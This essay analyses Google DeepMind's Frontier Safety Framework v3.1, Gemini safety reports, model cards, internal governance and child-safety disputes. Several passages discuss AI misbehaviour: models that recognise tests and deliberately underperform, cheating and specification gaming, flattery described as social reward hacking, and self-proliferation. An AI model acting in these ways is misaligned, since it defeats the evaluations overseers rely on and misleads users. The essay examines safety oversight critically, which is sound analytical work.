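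*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, lists the TCLs and the higher security level for misuse as the two main changes in that version. The TCLs matter more for the original argument, because the company now applies part of its precautionary procedure to harms that are less than severe. In the April 2026 update to their post, Flynn and colleagues say the TCLs help Google find and evaluate "less extreme risks sooner". So the TCLs do more than give early warning of severe harm, which the alert thresholds already do.

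This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that severe risks need a "radically different" approach from most others. It fits better with the reasoning about costs behind that claim, because work on severe harms can make precaution worthwhile for smaller ones. With the same invented figures as before (20 incidents to learn from, a one in ten chance of working), a $1 billion safeguard pays for itself only when each incident would do more than $500 million of damage. If Google has already built the safeguard against severe attacks and can extend it for $50 million, extending it pays for itself at $25 million an incident.

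That does not explain why cyberattacks and manipulation have no TCL. Google DeepMind writes only that it may add TCLs for other risks as its analysis of threats develops. One possible reason is that smaller cyberattacks happen often and defenders can learn from them, whereas even a small biological attack may do too much harm for society to wait for one and learn from it. That would be a reasonable place to draw the line, but the line would then depend on whether society can bear the first incident, and severity is only part of what determines that.

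Version 3.1 also relaxes the exclusion of structural risks, at least in its wording. In version 3.0, ML R&D capability was a risk factor for unspecified "other pathways to severe harm". In version 3.1, Google DeepMind names misalignment, misuse and structural risks as examples of those pathways.

The Framework's safeguards have not changed to match. They include limiting what the model can do, monitoring it, auditing it and training it to be aligned, along with measures against large-scale misuse. Strong security for the weights might delay a wider race by preventing their theft. But if Google's own use of the model drives progress faster than society can manage, none of these safeguards requires Google to slow down. Like the paper, the Framework identifies the structural danger but offers no remedy for it.

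### What the assessments found

Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google launched in late March 2025, did not reach any CCL, but the public did not learn this at launch. On 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released the model without a safety report. Critics said this broke commitments Google had made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024.

By November 2025 Google was publishing a separate document on such tests. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers CBRN, cyber, ML R&D and manipulation, along with the exploratory approach to misalignment. Gemini 3 Pro's successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, crossed the alert threshold for cyber. In July 2026 Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said that its evaluations had not yet found a model at a critical level, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026).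 If a model reached that level and Google lacked appropriate safeguards, she said, "we would not be launching".

Google was more cautious with Gemini 4 Argon. On 30 September 2026 it announced that it would withhold the model from the public for the time being (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). According to Kovacs's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (2026), Google first gave the model to a group of trusted cyber defenders, without the usual guardrails.

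This restricted release is not evidence either way about whether Argon had reached the cyber CCL. The Framework allows Google to skip the full assessment for a small release to trusted outsiders if a governance body finds the remaining risk acceptable. This exemption can apply even to a model at a CCL, if there is a safety case. Letting defenders find vulnerabilities before attackers do makes sense, but the exemption also means that a model's first users may receive it before staff have finished the tests.

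Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, runs to more than 90 pages and includes independent outside testing for CBRN, cyber and manipulation, as well as assessments against the new TCLs. The CBRN assessment also considers whether the model recognises tests and deliberately underperforms. Deliberate underperformance is a basic problem for capability thresholds, because a model that hides an ability will seem to be below a threshold it has passed.

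Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. It found that some parts of the work are becoming automated but that people remain involved. Based on these findings, Argon appears to be below both ML R&D CCLs.

The acceleration CCL has a weakness that better tests cannot remove. A model reaches it only when it "has been used" to make AI progress substantially faster, so Google can confirm that a model has reached it only after the speed-up has begun. The danger is that people will run out of time, and some of that time will already be lost when the threshold is met, so the threshold is not very precautionary. Google can act earlier if it sets the alert threshold low enough, and it can use its own records of how much AI is helping its researchers. It can judge this better than any outside tester, but it also has an obvious interest in finding that progress is still normal.

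### Judgement, governance and rival models

The most basic objection to the Framework is that Google decides both which harms are severe and how much risk is acceptable. The CBRN CCL, for example, refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale". Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 100,000 people from 1% to 1.1%. The attack is plainly severe, but the model adds 100 expected deaths a year. Whether the model has reached the CCL depends on how Google's staff read the phrase.

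Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis", because the science is still developing. It says that safeguards should be proportionate to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation", and that it brings in outside experts as needed. Some judgement is unavoidable, and publishing detailed attack scenarios could help attackers. But Google could publish the number of deaths or the amount of damage it counts as severe without helping them. Google also has a conflict of interest, because it decides whether the danger justifies a delay and would lose money from one.

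This would matter less if outsiders knew who made the decision. The governance section of version 3.1 is three sentences long. It describes the internal structure as "well-established and comprehensive" and mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews and procedures for escalating concerns. It does not name a committee or official who can stop a launch, or explain what happens when safety staff and product staff disagree.

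Darth Sahara (2026), in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, reported in August that in September Google would move 90 specialists who assess Gemini's risks, including CBRN threats, from DeepMind to its unit for public policy and government relations. The move might make them more independent of the people who build the models, but it might also expose them to new pressures, since their new colleagues represent Google to governments.

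Another objection is that, when deciding whether safeguards against misuse are good enough, Google can consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. If a rival's model is equally capable and has weak safeguards, Google reasons that releasing its own adds little risk. The CCL, by contrast, measures extra harm against a world without generative AI. A model can therefore be dangerous enough to reach the CCL and still need only modest safeguards, because a similarly dangerous model is already available.

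The argument is fairly good for a single release, because an attacker who can easily get help elsewhere gains little from one more model. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them, and each can truthfully say that its own release changed little. A second model also gives attackers another set of safeguards to try to break. Google DeepMind answers that many safeguards protect society only if the whole industry adopts them. This supports common rules, but the Framework cannot impose them on other developers.

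For ML R&D and misalignment, Google does not list rivals' capabilities among the factors for judging deployment safeguards. That is the right choice, because a badly aligned model at another company does not make Google's any safer. Google still compares itself with other companies on security, where matching the protection they give similar models can be enough, even though anyone who steals the weights can remove the safeguards trained into the model.

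## Where Google says it handles other harms

In the launch post for the paper, Dragan and colleagues write that AGI safety "complements" Google's other responsibility work, which covers issues such as harmful content, bias and transparency. In the Framework, Google DeepMind leaves lesser risks to Google's wider "responsibility and safety practices". It adds that considerations outside the Framework may lead to stricter safeguards than the Framework requires, so a model can pass every test in the Framework and still need more work before release.

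These wider practices are supposed to follow Google's AI Principles, a short public statement of aims from 2018 that Google revised in February 2025. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), the revision reflects the company's latest understanding of AI's opportunities and risks. The old version listed applications that Google would not pursue, such as weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. The new version has no such list and asks for appropriate human oversight, testing and safeguards, and care to avoid unfair bias. It is much harder for outsiders to tell whether oversight was appropriate than to look for a product that broke a ban.

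### Who reviews what

Dragan and colleagues name two internal councils. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviews Google DeepMind's research, projects and collaborations against the AI Principles. In April 2025 its co-chairs were Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, then senior director of responsibility. The AGI Safety Council, led by Shane Legg, analyses risks from AGI and recommends safety measures. It focuses particularly on "extreme risks" from powerful future systems, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*. The split between the councils therefore roughly follows the paper's limit to severe harms.

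In March 2026, Google DeepMind listed the same three people as leaders of the councils. That August, Google announced new leadership for DeepMind in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, so the list may be out of date.

Google describes both councils mainly as advisers and reviewers. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, according to the Progress Report, and other forums review the many applications that Google builds on its models. The Launch Review forum may well be the "appropriate governance function" that has to accept the remaining risk under the Framework. If so, Google has partly answered the complaint that nobody outside knows who makes that decision. But version 3.1 of the Framework, published two months after the Progress Report, does not name the forum.

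Google also has an AGI Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and board members of Alphabet, its parent company. The council advises on the long-term effects of AGI, including how to spread the benefits widely and reach agreement on international standards. Of these bodies, it has the remit closest to structural risks. It can only give "perspectives and recommendations", though some of its members run the company.

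The research teams are divided in a similar way. In an August 2024 post on the Alignment Forum, Rohin Shah and colleagues described an AGI Safety and Alignment team that worked on existential risk and on the Framework. A separate Gemini Safety team handled safety training for the models Google was already selling. Anca Dragan led the organisation that contained both teams at the time, so she could have passed lessons between them.

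Google's testing is less neatly divided. In answers that the OECD published, Google lists child safety among the risks it tests for in frontier models, alongside offensive cybersecurity and self-proliferation (a model's ability to spread copies of itself). Google explains that only some of the risks it has mapped make sense to test at the model level. Unlike the paper, which separates harms by severity, this approach separates them by whether they show up in the model itself or only in a particular product.

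The same staff work on both severe and lesser harms. The risk assessors Google decided to move from DeepMind to its policy unit also study the psychological effects of chatbots, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report. Some staff feared that the move would reduce the team's independence and make it harder to spot dangers in new models, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026).

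Google made the best case against this move in April 2024, when it transferred other responsibility staff into DeepMind. In *Building for our AI future*, it said it wanted them "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". If that closeness was useful, moving this team away from the models is a disadvantage. The disadvantage may be small if the team keeps its access to unreleased models, but that depends on internal arrangements. Since the team covers both kinds of harm, losing that access would also weaken the work on severe risks.

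### Everyday harms in practice

Google's procedure for most everyday harms is a fairly good example of "observe and mitigate". Its content policies cover what Gemini should not produce in areas such as child safety, dangerous content, sexual content and medical information. A separate Prohibited Use Policy lists what users may not do. Staff train the model to follow the content policies and add filters that can block or redirect an answer. They release products in stages to allow time to deal with different languages and regions. After launch, they look for new problems in usage logs, user feedback and social media, and use what they find to improve the product.

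Business customers do some of this work themselves. Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* describes a built-in filter for child sexual abuse material and copied text that customers cannot adjust, and other tools that they can tailor to their own products. Tailoring makes sense for content whose harm depends on the setting, since a crime novelist and a homework app, for example, need different limits on violence.

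Google also uses some of the paper's remedies on a small scale. Shah and colleagues suggested automatic checks on an AI system's actions as a defence against mistakes, and Google has built one for the version of Gemini that carries out tasks in Chrome. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews each proposed action and blocks any that does not match what the user wants. Another safeguard limits the agent to data related to its task, and the user must confirm payments, social media posts and the use of passwords. The worst likely outcome is an unwanted purchase or a leaked password, so Google can tolerate failures and learn from them.

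Child safety is the exception, because a new model has to meet child-safety thresholds before launch. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), the model card for a version released in August, reports that the model met them. A model card is a short public document on how a developer built and tested a model. No single child-safety failure would significantly harm humanity, yet Google sets a minimum standard in advance, much as it does for severe harm, presumably because it would be unacceptable to wait until a child is hurt and learn from that.

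For other content, the card compares the new model with its predecessor, Gemini 3.6 Flash:

| Automated test | Change, in percentage points | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text safety | +1.17 | Worse |
| Safety across several languages | −0.48 | Better |
| Safety of text answers about images | None | Same |
| Tone of refusals | −0.47 | Worse |
| Unjustified refusals | +0.84 | Worse |

Google DeepMind concludes that the two models perform similarly. Its staff reviewed the flagged answers by hand and found the losses were overwhelmingly false alarms or "not egregious". Specialists outside the model's development team also tried to provoke harmful answers (red teaming) and found the new model's safety similar or better.

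That may well be right, but these figures cannot establish it, because they give only the change and not the starting level. A rise of 1.17 points more than doubles the failure rate if the old model broke the text policies in 1% of tests, but hardly matters if it broke them in 30%. Small losses could also build up, since rises of this size over five releases would add almost six points, though each card would show only 1.17. Readers cannot add up the changes across cards, because Google DeepMind warns that it has improved its tests and that the results are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards.

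The Framework assessment is in a separate part of the card and has a different form. For each kind of severe risk, Google DeepMind states whether the model reached a threshold and summarises why. Gemini 3.7 Flash reached no CCL or TCL, though it crossed the alert thresholds for CBRN and cyber. The CBRN result is puzzling because the model is close enough to the CCL to set off the alert but is still below the TCL, which is the lower threshold. Perhaps Google sets the alert threshold very cautiously, or the tests for the two levels measure different skills.

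So the reader gets a verdict on severe harms and relative scores on everyday ones. The card has no separate score for bias, which Dragan and colleagues mention as part of the company's other work. Google Cloud does say that Google evaluates Gemini for both bias and toxicity.

Misalignment is harder to divide this way. In the loss-of-control chapter of its October report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google assesses cheating, overreach and specification gaming, in which a model follows the letter of its instructions but not their purpose. Most instances do little damage, but Google still studies them in the context of severe risk, which is sensible if small failures can grow into large ones.

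### Research on social and multi-agent harms

Google DeepMind also researches the harms that the paper excludes. The largest piece of this work is *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a 267-page report by the philosopher Iason Gabriel and colleagues. Its central idea, according to The Next Web's *Meet the philosopher inside Google DeepMind*, is that alignment is a four-way relationship between the AI system, its user, its developer and society.

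This is a broader idea than the one in the 2025 paper, where a system is misaligned if it goes against its developer's intent. Suppose an assistant flatters its users, and the developer is happy because they enjoy it and come back more often. Under the 2025 definition, it is unclear that anything has gone wrong. Under Gabriel's, the assistant can still be failing society, or failing its users by giving them what they like instead of what is good for them. He calls this kind of flattery "social reward hacking".

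The Next Web partly credits Gabriel for Google's decision to train its models not to pretend to be people. This modest measure relates to one of the structural risks in the paper, that AI companions might draw people away from human relationships. It also shows that a single developer can act on such a risk without waiting for new institutions.

More recent work looks at what happens when many AI agents interact. In September 2025, Google researchers examined an economy in which agents trade with each other at a scale and speed that people cannot directly oversee. They proposed measures such as identifiers for agents and closed environments for testing agent markets. In December, *Distributional AGI Safety* considered the possibility that AGI may first appear as a network of agents that individually lack general intelligence but together could do complex work that no single agent could.

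The Framework is poorly suited to this possibility because its thresholds apply to one model at a time. Even tests that give a model extra tools may miss a network of models from several companies, each below every threshold. The December paper therefore recommends defences for the whole system, such as controlled markets for agents, circuit breakers that halt activity when something goes wrong, and oversight of how agents behave as a group.

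Most of these defences need cooperation between companies, and probably regulation, which supports the paper's reason for leaving structural risks out. But Google has more influence here than most developers. According to the AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted by MIT, Google launched Agent2Agent, an open protocol for communication between agents, and another protocol for payments by agents. Because Google helps to write these protocols, it could build some of its researchers' proposals into them. In the Progress Report, Google presents the proposals as research, not as conditions for a launch.

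### What outsiders can check

The dispute over the missing safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro concerned everyday harms as well as severe ones. Google had promised the White House reports covering both dangerous capabilities and "societal risks such as fairness and bias" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). Without the report, outsiders could not check Google's work on either.

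A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that the company had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The model card, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (2025), is dated 16 April, about three weeks after the launch. It was six pages long, according to Fortune, and Google planned to publish a fuller technical report only once for each family of models. Google called it inaccurate to say that it had gone back on its commitments, and still described the model as a preview.

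Kevin Bankston, who advises the Center for Democracy and Technology on AI governance, thought the card's timing and missing test results suggested that Google had not finished its safety testing before release. He also thought it possible that Google now held back results until a model reached all its users. In comments that CryptoRank reproduced, Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy complained that nobody could confirm whether Google was keeping its promises. These criticisms show that Google was slow to publish and disclosed little, but not that it skipped any tests.

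Google has since become quicker to publish model cards. The index in Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates the Gemini 3 Pro card 18 November 2025, the day the model came out. Google also names several outside organisations that test its models, including Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, but the Progress Report describes their work mainly as a check on the Framework. For the Gemini app, the AI Agent Index found that Google mentions external raters without naming them.

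Less evidence is available for ordinary content. Google reports that one of its red teams completed more than 350 exercises in 2025, covering text, audio, images, video and AI agents. That count is evidence of effort, but it doesn't measure how often the exercises found a problem or how often users encounter one.

Child safety is a good test of Google's account because it is the everyday harm for which Google sets a minimum standard before launch. In September 2025 Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews media and technology for families, rated Gemini "high risk" for children and teenagers. It examined a version for under-13s and one with protections for teenagers, and concluded that both were essentially the adult product with superficial changes, according to Storyboard18's *Google Gemini deemed 'high risk' for kids in new safety report* (2025).

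Google disputed the assessment. It told the news site TechCrunch that it had safeguards for users under 18, and that Common Sense Media seemed to have referred to features those users could not access. But it conceded that some of Gemini's answers had not worked as intended, and it added further safeguards. Google's *A roadmap for safer generative AI for young people* describes policies against content that promotes disordered eating or dangerous exercise, and software that detects risky questions and either blocks them or gives a safer answer.

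The two sides mostly offer different kinds of evidence. Common Sense Media judged the design of the products and did not count children who had come to harm. Google lists its safeguards without reporting how often they fail. But Google's concession is an example of "observe and mitigate", with an outside organisation doing some of the observing. To judge how well the strategy protects children, outsiders would need to know how often young users receive harmful answers and how long Google takes to fix the cause. Google can best estimate both because it has the usage logs and the complaints.
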